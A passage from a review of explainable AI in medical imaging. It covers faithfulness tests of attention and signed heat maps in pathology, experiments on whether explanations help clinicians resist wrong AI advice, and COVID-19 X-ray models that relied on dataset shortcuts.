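They ranked six methods and a random order from 1 (best) to 7 on every slide. Single averaged 1.8, LRP 2.1 and integrated gradients 2.8. Attention and two simple gradient methods averaged between 4.4 and 5.9, and in many settings were hard to distinguish from the random order. Attention did somewhat better on classification than on predicting survival or a continuous value. The best method also depended on the model. LRP was consistently the most faithful for transformers, in which patches influence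 one another before the model combines them.

Tests that remove parts of an image suit pathology better than X-rays. A slide model already accepts any number of patches, so testers can leave patches out instead of painting over them. Even so, a slide with nearly all its tumor removed may be unusual, and a model could respond to that.

The test also puts attention at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it favors methods that rank supporting patches highest and opposing patches lowest, which attention isn't meant to do. Attention might do better in a test of which patches matter in either direction. But the current test matches how people usually read the map, with red as evidence for the diagnosis.

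Most of the benchmark's researchers had also worked on the LRP method, and three have ties to Aignostics, a pathology AI company. But LRP did not perform best overall, which makes the result easier to trust.

Signed maps aren't always faithful either. Integrated gradients was in the top group in 2026, but on the transformer models of Hense and colleagues it was no better than random in three of four tasks. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) also found it weak on a CLAM model for lung cancer. On slides of adenocarcinoma, one of the two cancer types, it scored 0.162, compared with 0.147 for random maps and 0.312 for the paper's own variant. A developer would have to run the test on the actual model to choose a method.

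### The checks that maps usually get

Most published attention maps are checked by eye. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) compares a map with the area a pathologist outlined and reports "notable consistency and overlap". For *LadderMIL* (2025), one histopathologist with 25 years of experience examined the maps. Pathologists also reviewed the maps in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), but that paper is more careful and calls them qualitative evidence, not pixel-level validation.

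An outline of the tumor might reveal the problem in the two-patch example. If patch A is benign tissue outside it, the map will overlap poorly with the outline, but this won't show whether the model or the map is wrong.

Stretching the color scale, already a problem with Grad-CAM, can also make an attention map look more decisive than it is. If attention were spread equally over 10,000 patches, each would have a weight of 0.0001. If the actual weights run from 0.00009 to 0.00011 and software fits the color scale to that range, these tiny differences will range from deep blue to bright red. *A deep learning framework for efficient pathology image analysis* (2025) displayed maps from two models on a shared color scale, and one model's attention often looked nearly uniform across the slide. Pathologists who approve a map without seeing its scale may be approving contrast that the software created.

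Researchers have been slow to stop treating attention maps as explanations. *Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk Prediction Based on Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) describes attention scores as the "diagnostic importance" of each region and suggests that the maps could build trust. *FOCUS* (2026) introduced a model for brain and spinal cord tumors seven months after the benchmark and used attention maps to examine whether the model's predictions were based on meaningful tissue. Innani and colleagues list highlighting the patches that drive a decision as one of attention's strengths. They recommend comparing the maps with expert-marked regions and measured tissue features, and testing them across scanners, stains and hospitals. These checks assess the maps' localization and stability but not their faithfulness.

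### Mutations and survival

Some models predict things that pathologists can't reliably see, such as whether a tumor has a TP53 mutation or how long the patient will live. Nobody can outline the correct region for these predictions. An expert may recognize tumor under the map's red patches, but that is weak evidence for the map when most of the slide is tumor. Chang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer*, found that studies predicting such markers from routine slides often present maps without validating them.

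Attention maps are least informative when a model predicts survival or a numerical score. A red area on a survival map could mean that the tissue suggests a long life or a short one. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues retrained a model that scores a DNA repair defect in breast cancer, for which doctors use a cutoff of 42. The new model predicted the distance from 42, so that a signed map could separate tissue suggesting a higher score from tissue suggesting a lower one. The attention map marked much the same structures as the signed maps but couldn't make that distinction. For survival in kidney cancer, the attention map marked considerably different tissue from the signed maps. In both cases, many attention maps were no more faithful than random ones.

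Patch removal still works for these predictions because it needs no expert outline. But if a model predicts poorly, a faithful map only shows how the model goes wrong. In the benchmark, AUCs for predicting TP53 mutations in lung cancer ranged from 0.62 to 0.71. In colorectal cancer, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification, treatment response*, judged the evidence to be comparatively strong for predicting microsatellite instability, a genetic marker, and at an early stage for predicting survival.

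For some molecular predictions, laboratory measurements can provide the missing ground truth. Spatial transcriptomics measures gene activity at many points across a piece of tissue. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues used it on four breast cancer slides, which they divided into small regions. They trained a model to predict a gene's total activity in each region, without data on where in the region the gene was active. Then they compared the maps with the measurements at each point.

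For the gene FASN, maps from LRP, integrated gradients and Single had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 with the measurements on three of the four slides. For ERBB2, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.64. Attention did worse for both genes. These results are encouraging, but they cover only four patients and two genes, which the team chose partly because a model could predict them well. The approach also requires a property that can be measured separately in each patch, which rules out survival because it is an outcome for the whole patient.

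Signed maps can also help explain a particular mistake. Hense and colleagues describe a tumor that their model wrongly classified as HPV-negative. The LRP map showed evidence for HPV at the tumor's border, where a pathologist found many immune cells, a known sign of infection. Inside the tumor, the map showed stronger evidence against HPV. The Single method failed on this slide, giving every patch a score between 0.95 and 0.97 although the model's score for the whole slide was close to zero.

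A faithful map that marks something unexpected is harder to interpret. For each HPV-positive slide, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues took the top tenth of patches from the LRP map and counted the cells of each type. The slides fell into four groups and one outlier. In one group, the patches contained many immune cells within the tumor, as a pathologist would expect. In another, they contained many immune cells outside the tumor, and every slide came from a tonsil. HPV-related tumors often arise there, so the model may have learned to recognize the tonsil, which would be a shortcut.

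A third group included five HPV-positive slides on which a pathologist found none of the typical signs of the virus. The team suggests that the model may have detected patterns the pathologist didn't recognize. But it could equally have relied on another shortcut, and the attention map can't show which explanation is right. Testing the model only on tonsil tumors, some with HPV and some without, would at least show whether it can do more than recognize the tonsil.

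The choice of map also affects this kind of research. *FOCUS* used its model's attention scores to select patches, then grouped them to look for tissue types associated with molecular features of brain tumors. If the scores are highest for irrelevant patches, the grouping is based on the wrong tissue.

### What pathologists make of explanations

Even a faithful attention map shows only where the evidence was. *SCALE* (2026) makes this criticism and instead proposes whole-slide counterfactuals to reveal which tissue features drive a prediction. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) tests how closely a model's behavior matches readable rules about combinations of tissue features. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that users can inspect and correct, and reports accuracy comparable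 to that of leading models.

*The explainability paradox* (Evans et al., 2022) used mixed methods, including interviews, to study how pathologists responded to several kinds of explanation. The pathologists clearly preferred visual explanations, but this doesn't show that they diagnosed more accurately with pictures or could tell a faithful map from an unfaithful one. A signed map would also suit this preference, so developers could switch from attention maps without asking pathologists to accept a less familiar format. But they would have to explain the second color, since a pathologist used to attention maps might read blue as "unimportant" when it means "evidence against".

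## Do explanations help clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

Researchers have so far found little experimental evidence that explanations help clinicians notice when the AI is wrong. When clinicians were given wrong advice, explanations made no clear difference to how often they followed it. Explanations raised accuracy in several studies, but the clearest gains came when the AI was right.

### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

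Automation bias can be severe even when the software offers only a suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

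When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their share still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

Vendors and researchers often present explanations as a protection against clinicians following wrong AI advice. To test that claim, researchers have to include some wrong advice and measure how much of the resulting loss in accuracy the explanations prevent.

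### Heat maps on irrelevant tissue

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They reviewed short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause in each case.

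Participants first read two cases without AI and were right in 73.0 percent of their judgments. They then read six cases with AI predictions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the predictions alone (231 people) or with heat maps (226 people). The predictions came from a standard model in three of the six cases and from a deliberately biased model in the other three.

Malcom and Smith's article for the researchers' university, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Another biased model predicted heart failure in overweight patients, and its heat maps highlighted body fat, one of the researchers told Axios in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

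The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73.0 percent baseline, in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, participants who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The maps might have slightly worsened performance, or they might have prevented almost two-thirds of the loss. The study therefore shows that heat maps don't make a biased model harmless, though they could still have a useful partial benefit.

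The Hospitalist reported that most of the loss came from lower specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom the clinician correctly clears. Participants were therefore mainly diagnosing diseases that the patients didn't have. Sarah Jabbour told the magazine that the team had made the explanations obvious, with the model focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease, and that she had expected participants to notice.

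This result suggests that faithfulness alone would not make heat maps a safeguard. These maps highlighted irrelevant tissue, as faithful maps of a biased model should, yet most of the harm remained. Clinicians would presumably find a model's bias harder to notice if the map highlighted a chest drain beside a collapsed lung.

The explanations may have failed to help because they were hard to interpret, though. To use the pneumonia model's map, a doctor had to see a red patch over bone, work out that bone density reveals age, and conclude that the model was basing its prediction on age. That is difficult for someone who doesn't read X-rays for a living. In Malcom and Smith's article, Jabbour says that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". Radiologists might have done better, but the study didn't include them as a group.

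Combining the two rows of the table also favors the heat maps, although the differences between the two columns could easily be due to chance. If the estimates are right, a hospital using predictions alone would lose accuracy overall once more than about a fifth of its cases came from a biased model. With heat maps, the threshold would be about a third. These results are a better reason to run a larger study than to buy heat maps.

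### Boxes and example images

Another experiment, run online in 2022, had 220 participants: 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays, first alone and then with advice they were told came from an AI tool. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two.

The researchers showed one group a "local" explanation, a box around the region that had supposedly led to the diagnosis, similar to a heat map. They showed the other group a "global" explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's. No group went without an explanation, so the experiment can show which kind worked better but not whether either was better than none.

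When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes gave the correct diagnosis in 92.8 percent of readings, compared with 85.3 percent for those who saw example X-rays. This is a substantial benefit of 7.5 points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 11 calculated from the published counts. The physicians who saw boxes also spent less time on the advice, about 19 seconds instead of 23.

When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply in both groups, to 23.6 percent with boxes and 26.1 percent with examples. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (interval roughly −11 to 6 points). These rough intervals don't account for each physician reading several cases, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

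Two of the eight patients had a pneumothorax. When the AI tool correctly identified it, physicians agreed in 297 of 313 readings (95 percent). When the tool incorrectly diagnosed pneumonia instead, 26 of 115 readings (23 percent) were correct. The physicians had opened the X-ray before seeing any advice and could return to it at any time.

The boxes were probably still the better choice overall. Suppose an AI tool is right for 95 of 100 patients and physicians respond as they did in this experiment. With boxes, they would correctly diagnose about 89 patients, and with examples about 82. In both groups, they would catch only about one of the tool's five errors. An explanation can therefore raise accuracy by making physicians more likely to accept correct advice, without helping them reject incorrect advice.

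### Studies with no wrong advice

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, provide the most favorable evidence in radiology. They tested 223 American and Canadian physicians, 106 of them radiologists and 117 in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician received a written diagnosis for eight chest X-rays. On four of the X-rays, arrows pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on. The advice was labeled as coming from either an AI system or a radiologist. The analysis excluded two of the eight cases, one because the patient was healthy and the other because a technical fault removed the arrows.

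With arrows, non-radiologists' accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points (p = 0.042). Radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4 points, which could have been chance (p = 0.120). Radiologists were already right most of the time, so they had little room to improve, though they seemed to gain more on the hardest case. Non-radiologists were 86.8 percent accurate when they saw arrows on advice labeled as AI, close to radiologists' 88.0 percent with unmarked advice labeled as human. That would matter at night in a small hospital, where an emergency physician often has to read the X-ray.

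Gaube and colleagues also report that arrows multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.30 (1.37 to 3.85), but because of how they built their statistical model, this figure applies to advice labeled as human. For advice labeled as AI, the model implies about 1.3. The difference may be due to chance, but 2.30 shouldn't be quoted as the benefit of explaining an AI's advice.

All of the advice in this experiment was correct, and Gaube and colleagues counted physicians as accurate if they agreed with it. A participant who clicked "agree" every time without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100 percent. The results would look the same whether the arrows helped physicians see the disease or simply made the advice more persuasive.

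The team chose this design to test an ideal case, and worried that an error among only eight cases would make the advisor look incompetent. They also think their participants would have followed wrong advice, as many physicians had in an earlier experiment with the same cases. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) has the same limitation, which its researchers acknowledge, so neither study can show whether explanations help anyone notice an error.

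Sayres and colleagues (2019) found early signs of the problem in a study that gave eye doctors an AI's grades for diabetic eye disease together with heat maps. Compared with reading unaided, the doctors were more accurate on patients with the disease but less accurate on patients without it.

### Explanations in a dermatologist's own words

Concept-based explanations might work better than a red patch because a dermatologist can check them more easily. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues studied AI advice in dermatology more generally in *Human-computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020). They compared several ways to display a network's output, including a probability for every diagnosis and a set of similar images. The probabilities were more useful than the similar images. Faulty AI advice misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

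*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lists the recognized features of melanoma it detects and outlines where each one appears. Clinicians diagnosed photographs of melanomas and harmless moles in three phases, first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation. The comparison between the first two phases covers 109 clinicians, and the comparison between the last two covers 116.

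Seeing the AI's diagnosis alone raised clinicians' average balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, from 66.2 to 72.3 percent. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2 percent, a further increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.34). With the explanation, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same.

More worryingly, clinicians agreed with the AI's wrong diagnoses 63 percent of the time without the explanation and 67.9 percent with it, though the average increase of 4.8 points is uncertain (−1.2 to 10.9). They also agreed with the AI more often overall, by a statistically significant 2.4 points (0.65 to 4.2). The explanation seems to have made clinicians slightly more likely to agree with the AI, and there is no sign that it helped them notice when it was wrong.

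*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same group, had more favorable results. Dermatologists' eyes were tracked as they each read 16 photographs, half of them of melanomas. Among 76 dermatologists, balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 percent with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7 percent with the explanation, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.013). Of these dermatologists, 34 improved and 20 got worse.

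The team offers several reasons why explanations helped this time. The AI was more accurate (86.5 percent on its test images, compared with 81 percent in the earlier study). The dermatologists only had to diagnose, whereas the earlier participants also had to rate their confidence and trust for every image. The new system also displayed only its highest-confidence explanation, while the old one listed every feature it had predicted, including doubtful ones. This last change is easy for a developer to make and would be worth testing separately.

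The dermatologists always saw the explanation second, on photographs they had already diagnosed, so some of the gain may have come from a second look. Randomizing the order would have settled this. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors rarely remember medical images well enough for the order to matter, but the memory research they cite concerns radiology.

The gain may also have come from dermatologists deferring to the AI. In the readings used for the eye-tracking analysis, they agreed with the AI in 644 of 753 cases without the explanation and in 658 with it. A dermatologist who is right 80 percent of the time will usually benefit from following an AI that is right more often, whether or not she understands how it reached its answer.

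### Confidence and trust can move without accuracy

Many studies ask clinicians whether an explanation made them trust the AI. Trust is useful only if it rises when the AI is right and falls when it is wrong, and a single rating can't show whether it does. The table lists these ratings alongside accuracy for four experiments.

| Experiment | Accuracy | Confidence in own diagnosis | Opinion of the AI |
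|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues (2024): explanation added | No clear change | Up 12% | Trust up 18% |
| Gaube and colleagues: arrows added | Up for non-radiologists | No clear change | Quality rating slightly up for non-radiologists |
| Chest X-rays, 2022: boxes instead of examples | Up when the AI was right | No clear change | No clear change in rated usefulness |
| Breast cancer, 28 clinicians: more detailed explanations | Down | Not given | No clear change in trust |

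The last row comes from the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026). In that breast cancer study, clinicians also found the explanations harder to understand as the researchers added detail.

In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians became more confident in their own diagnoses but not clearly more accurate. That could harm patients, because a doctor who is unsure may order a biopsy or ask a colleague, and an explanation that removes the doubt but not the error makes those checks less likely.

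The same clinicians didn't trust the AI less when it showed low confidence. During the explanation phase, the system displayed whether each prediction was confident or uncertain, and their trust scores averaged 6.95 for confident predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones. Their trust depended much more on whether the AI's prediction matched their own, averaging 7.55 when it did and 4.8 when it didn't.

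Explanations can also influence physicians in ways that their ratings don't show. In the 2022 experiment with boxes and example X-rays, physicians rated the two kinds of explanation about equally useful. Yet they followed advice more quickly when it came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong, and they seem to have been unaware of the effect. A developer relying on a questionnaire would have missed both the improvement in accuracy and the risk.

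The pattern is similar across the wider literature. Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies, published up to November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. Of the 33 that explicitly measured trust, 24 reported an increase. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found a harmful effect, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

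### Why an explanation might fail to warn

Automation bias is the best-tested effect discussed here. The mammography study compared the same radiologists' accuracy with right and wrong AI suggestions, and the drop with wrong suggestions was far too large to be chance. The study shows that people follow wrong advice, but not whether explanations make the problem better or worse.

One proposal is that clinicians treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. An AI that marks a region and names a feature seems more reliable, so the doctor may check its answer less. The rise in trust among the melanoma readers and the faster agreement when boxes were shown both fit this proposal. But clinicians may have been responding to the information in the boxes and feature lists.

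To separate the two, researchers could show clinicians an explanation with no real content. A team studying insulin doses did something close to this in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026). In ten cases, they kept the AI's recommended dose but shuffled the contributions shown for each factor, without telling the doctors. An imaging study could easily do the same by pairing each patient's prediction with another patient's heat map. If doctors trust the advice as much as they do with the correct map, they are responding to the presence of a map rather than to what it shows.

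Another proposal is that a mark draws the eye to one region and away from the rest of the image. This is plausible when the box is around a healthy patch of lung and the disease is elsewhere. The two pneumothorax patients in the 2022 experiment allow a crude check, since the wrong advice for both was pneumonia in a lower lobe. If the box had pulled attention away from the pneumothorax, physicians who saw it should have done worse than those who saw an example X-ray. Physicians found the pneumothorax in 11 of 45 readings (24 percent) with the box and 15 of 70 (21 percent) with the example. This doesn't support the proposal, but there were too few readings to rule it out.

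Eye tracking could test whether explanations change how carefully clinicians look at an image. In the 2025 melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. Dermatologists made more fixations per image with the explanation than without it, both when they agreed with the AI (16.7 compared with 14.2) and when they disagreed (22.7 compared with 19.6). So they didn't look less carefully overall. But the explanation also gave them more to look at, and a total count can't show whether they neglected the unmarked part of the mole.

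It is also possible that many clinicians don't understand what they are seeing. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 27 ophthalmologists whose understanding of six kinds of AI output often differed from how well they thought they understood them. If misunderstanding explains the result with the biased models, training might help. We can't tell whether it does from Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, because it recorded participants' diagnoses but not what they thought the maps meant.

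### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears when the results are split by whether the AI was right. Three experiments let us estimate how clinicians' accuracy changed when the AI was wrong. The melanoma study had only two possible diagnoses, so each extra agreement with a wrong AI was an extra error.

| Experiment | Comparison | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
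|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Heat map or none | +2.3 points (−2.7 to 7.2) |
| Chest X-rays, 2022 | Box or example X-ray | −2.5 points (about −11 to 6) |
| Chanda and colleagues (2024) | Named features or none | −4.8 points (−10.9 to 1.2) |

All three intervals include zero, and the estimates differ in direction. These papers therefore don't show that explanations make automation bias worse, although people sometimes draw that conclusion from them. The intervals also include effects that would matter to patients, so we can't conclude that explanations make no difference.

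The experiments were too small to find such effects. If an explanation raised the share of AI errors that physicians catch from 25 to 30 percent, researchers would need about 1,250 readings with wrong AI advice in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. The 2022 chest X-ray experiment had 191 in one group and 238 in the other.

A study that compares an explained AI with no AI will usually show a benefit, because the prediction itself helps. Ud Din and colleagues count 23 of 34 studies as showing that explanations improved clinical decisions. One of the 23 tested 35 neurosurgeons reading brain MRI scans. The review reports that their accuracy was 82.5 percent without AI, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent when a saliency map was added. The prediction therefore accounted for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points gained, and the further gain from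 the saliency map was not statistically significant. The count of 23 therefore overstates the case for explanations, though it is hard to say by how much.

Ud Din and colleagues counted how many results went in each direction and did not pool the effects in a meta-analysis. With so many kinds of explanation and comparison, a pooled number would be hard to interpret. They rated only eight of the studies as low risk of bias. The typical study had ten clinicians, and the largest had 118 non-expert participants.

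The studies also differ in who made the explanations. In two of the favorable results, radiologists drew the arrows or boxes by hand, so the marks were in the right place whenever the advice was right. No model produced the advice either, so there was no model for the explanations to be faithful to. These experiments show that a well-placed mark helps a doctor find disease, but they are much weaker evidence that a saliency map would help, because saliency maps often miss the disease even when the model's prediction is correct.

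Expertise doesn't explain the disagreement in any simple way. Gaube and colleagues found a clear benefit only for non-radiologists. In the 2024 melanoma study, the clinicians most involved in dermoscopy gained the most from explanations, while those who rarely practiced it lost accuracy. The 2025 study found no relation with years of experience. In the 2022 experiment, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only when the AI's stated confidence was high, while radiologists did so only when it was lower. Hospitals can't yet use these findings to decide which staff should see explanations.

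According to Ud Din and colleagues, the two studies that reduced reliance on wrong advice were, unlike the others, designed to do so. One used "frictional" AI, which deliberately makes advice harder to accept without thought, and the other presented contrasting explanations. In one of the two, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent with example-based explanations. The gain is modest, but it suggests that asking doctors to weigh alternatives may work better than giving them reasons for a single answer, as a standard heat map does.

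Some alarming results also lack the comparison needed to interpret them. In one study from the review, clinicians followed the AI on 86 percent of the cases it was set up to misclassify, despite the explanations. We can't blame the explanations without knowing how often the clinicians would have followed the prediction alone. In the mammography study, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of such cases wrongly after seeing only a suggested rating, with no explanation.

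### Pathology and written explanations

There is much less evidence from pathology. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) found that AI assistance could lead pathologists to make errors serious enough to affect patients, including missed cancers. Young pathologists were the most vulnerable, which matches the mammography results. The researchers suggest that showing the AI's confidence could help, but the melanoma readers who ignored that signal give reason for doubt.

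Other pathology studies still test the software without its users. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026) compared a prostate cancer system with the unaided consensus of 11 pathologists. The system colors suspected cancer on the slide, but no pathologist in the study worked with those overlays. The researchers acknowledge this and call automation bias in pathology an important but "incompletely characterised" risk. With attention maps, pathologists may read a red area as evidence of cancer when the model used it as evidence against cancer, and nobody seems to have measured how often this changes a diagnosis.

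Written explanations from language models could also strengthen automation bias, because a fluent paragraph that describes a mole in textbook terms may sound more certain than the model's prediction deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. Written explanations could instead weaken automation bias, because a sentence such as "the left lung edge is visible" makes a specific claim that a radiologist can check quickly, unlike a red blur. The same experiment would test both ideas by giving radiologists right and wrong predictions with and without the written explanations.

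### From online cases to real patients

Nearly all of these experiments used a handful of cases on a web page, and participants knew that nobody's treatment depended on their answers. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of radiographers and students, found lower accuracy than expected and attributed it partly to the setting. Participants used their own devices and saw the images of each examination one at a time, which isn't how they work.

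The error rates were also much higher than normal. Biased models supplied half of the AI cases in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, though a biased model can still be right about some of its three diagnoses. The advice was wrong in a quarter of cases in the 2022 chest X-ray experiment and 30 percent of cases in the main part of the mammography study. If clinicians noticed, they may have become more suspicious than they would be of a product that rarely fails, and the experiments would then understate automation bias. The melanoma studies also had an unusual mix of patients. Half of the moles in the 2025 study were melanomas, and doctors had already found every mole suspicious enough to biopsy.

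Short exposure could bias the results in the other direction. A radiologist who uses the same software for a year may learn that it mistakes skin folds for pneumothorax and recognize the heat map that accompanies this error. Eight cases are too few to learn this. Long use could also make people complacent, so it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

Researchers can make the setting more realistic without putting patients at risk. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), doctors treated six simulated patients with sepsis in a mock intensive care room. They examined a mannequin, reviewed the patient's data, and had to give a prescription to a researcher playing the nurse. The study concerned drug and fluid doses rather than images, but a radiology version could use a normal reading room and a full list of cases.

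Ud Din and colleagues identified only one study that tested explanations during live clinical work. In it, 45 emergency physicians saw an AI's predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps while treating patients. The model was highly accurate, yet the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. Ignoring an AI protects doctors from its errors but also prevents them from benefiting from it. Participants in the online experiments readily followed the AI's advice, so those experiments gave no reason to expect that physicians would ignore it.

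## When have explanations misled developers and reviewers?

During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several research teams published heat maps alongside models that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays. Another team then built models in the same way and found that they relied heavily on where an X-ray came from. The published heat maps hadn't revealed this, but heat maps helped the later team find it. The results differed mostly because of what the teams did after looking at their maps.

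### Models that recognized the source of an X-ray

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that many of the datasets took all their X-rays of infected patients from one set of sources and all their X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering on the image, would therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly.

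The team rebuilt such a dataset from 408 COVID-19 X-rays, collected from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 X-rays in the NIH collection. It built a second dataset in which both groups came from the same region of Spain, then trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

On new X-rays from the sources used in training, the AUC was above 0.99. When the networks were tested on the other dataset, it fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over chance. The drop remained when the team counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because X-rays printed in journals show unusually obvious disease, while many of the Spanish patients had only a positive laboratory test, and that difference could have explained the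 drop.

*Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) investigated the same danger using 655 COVID-19 X-rays and 1,069 pre-pandemic pneumonia X-rays, and cited DeGrave's results to support its own observations.

DeGrave and colleagues computed saliency maps to find out what the networks were using. Their method was a version of integrated gradients that compares each X-ray with many real ones instead of a single black image. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope, but they also frequently highlighted arrows drawn on X-rays for publication and laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the patient is which. On one infected patient's X-ray, the map highlighted only the diaphragm. A developer who showed only the maps that highlighted the lungs could have made the same network look sound.

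The team then edited the X-rays to test what the maps suggested. In one example, it swapped the laterality markers of an infected and an uninfected patient. With the infected patient's marker in place, the network raised the uninfected patient's probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to one in two. Only about four of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size had as large an effect. The opposite swap lowered the infected patient's probability only from almost 100 percent to about 99 percent, so the marker wasn't the network's only evidence.

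Testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognize a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-ray beam crossed the chest. The networks reached an AUC of at least 0.949 in every test, including on the dataset not used for training. Staff often use a different beam direction for patients too sick to stand, so a COVID-19 model could rely on this difference at both the original and the new hospital and appear to pass the test.

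### Did reassuring maps persuade anyone?

DeGrave and colleagues cite six papers whose datasets had this flaw. Three of the six promised interpretability or explanations in their titles. DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), reports that four of the six showed only one to three saliency maps each.

One of those four papers introduced DarkCovidNet, a network adapted for COVID-19. DeGrave's team later trained this design and eight others alongside its main network, and all ten did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals.

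These papers are close to a documented case of misjudgment. Their developers had explanations but still published impressive results from badly flawed data. But DeGrave doesn't describe what the maps in each paper highlighted, or whether the maps influenced the authors or the journals' referees. The team also examined retrained networks, not the original ones, and it is unclear exactly which images some of the developers had used.

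*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, by Bassi and Attux, offers clearer evidence that a heat map can look reassuring when the data is faulty. They report that their heat maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important for COVID-19, yet their experiments revealed a bias in the database. Bassi and Attux found the bias themselves, so the maps didn't mislead them. Neither example is a documented case of a developer or reviewer who trusted a reassuring map and later turned out to be wrong.

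Some shortcuts would be hard to see on any heat map. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, using models that were each built to detect one particular shortcut. If such a model could separate infected from uninfected patients, the collection contained that shortcut. The study found two shortcuts in COVIDx, image sharpness and contrast, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Sharpness can vary across the whole image, so a heat map cannot display it well.

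### What a review of the COVID-19 models found

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed the wider literature on COVID-19 models for chest X-rays and CT scans. They assessed the papers without running the models and concluded that none of the models was ready for clinical use.

The search covered papers from January to early October 2020. Of the 319 papers read in full, only 61 described their methods well enough for a detailed review. Of those 61, 54 had a high risk of bias in the patients, the model's inputs, the diagnosis or the analysis. The other seven had an unclear risk in at least one of these areas. Of the 37 papers that used deep learning, 29 did not report testing their models on external data.

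Sixteen of the 61 papers used a collection of X-rays from children aged one to five as their comparison group. A model could separate these from the X-rays of adults with COVID-19 by telling children from adults. Another paper claimed to have tested its model on outside data, but the model's developers had not realized that the test collection contained the training images.

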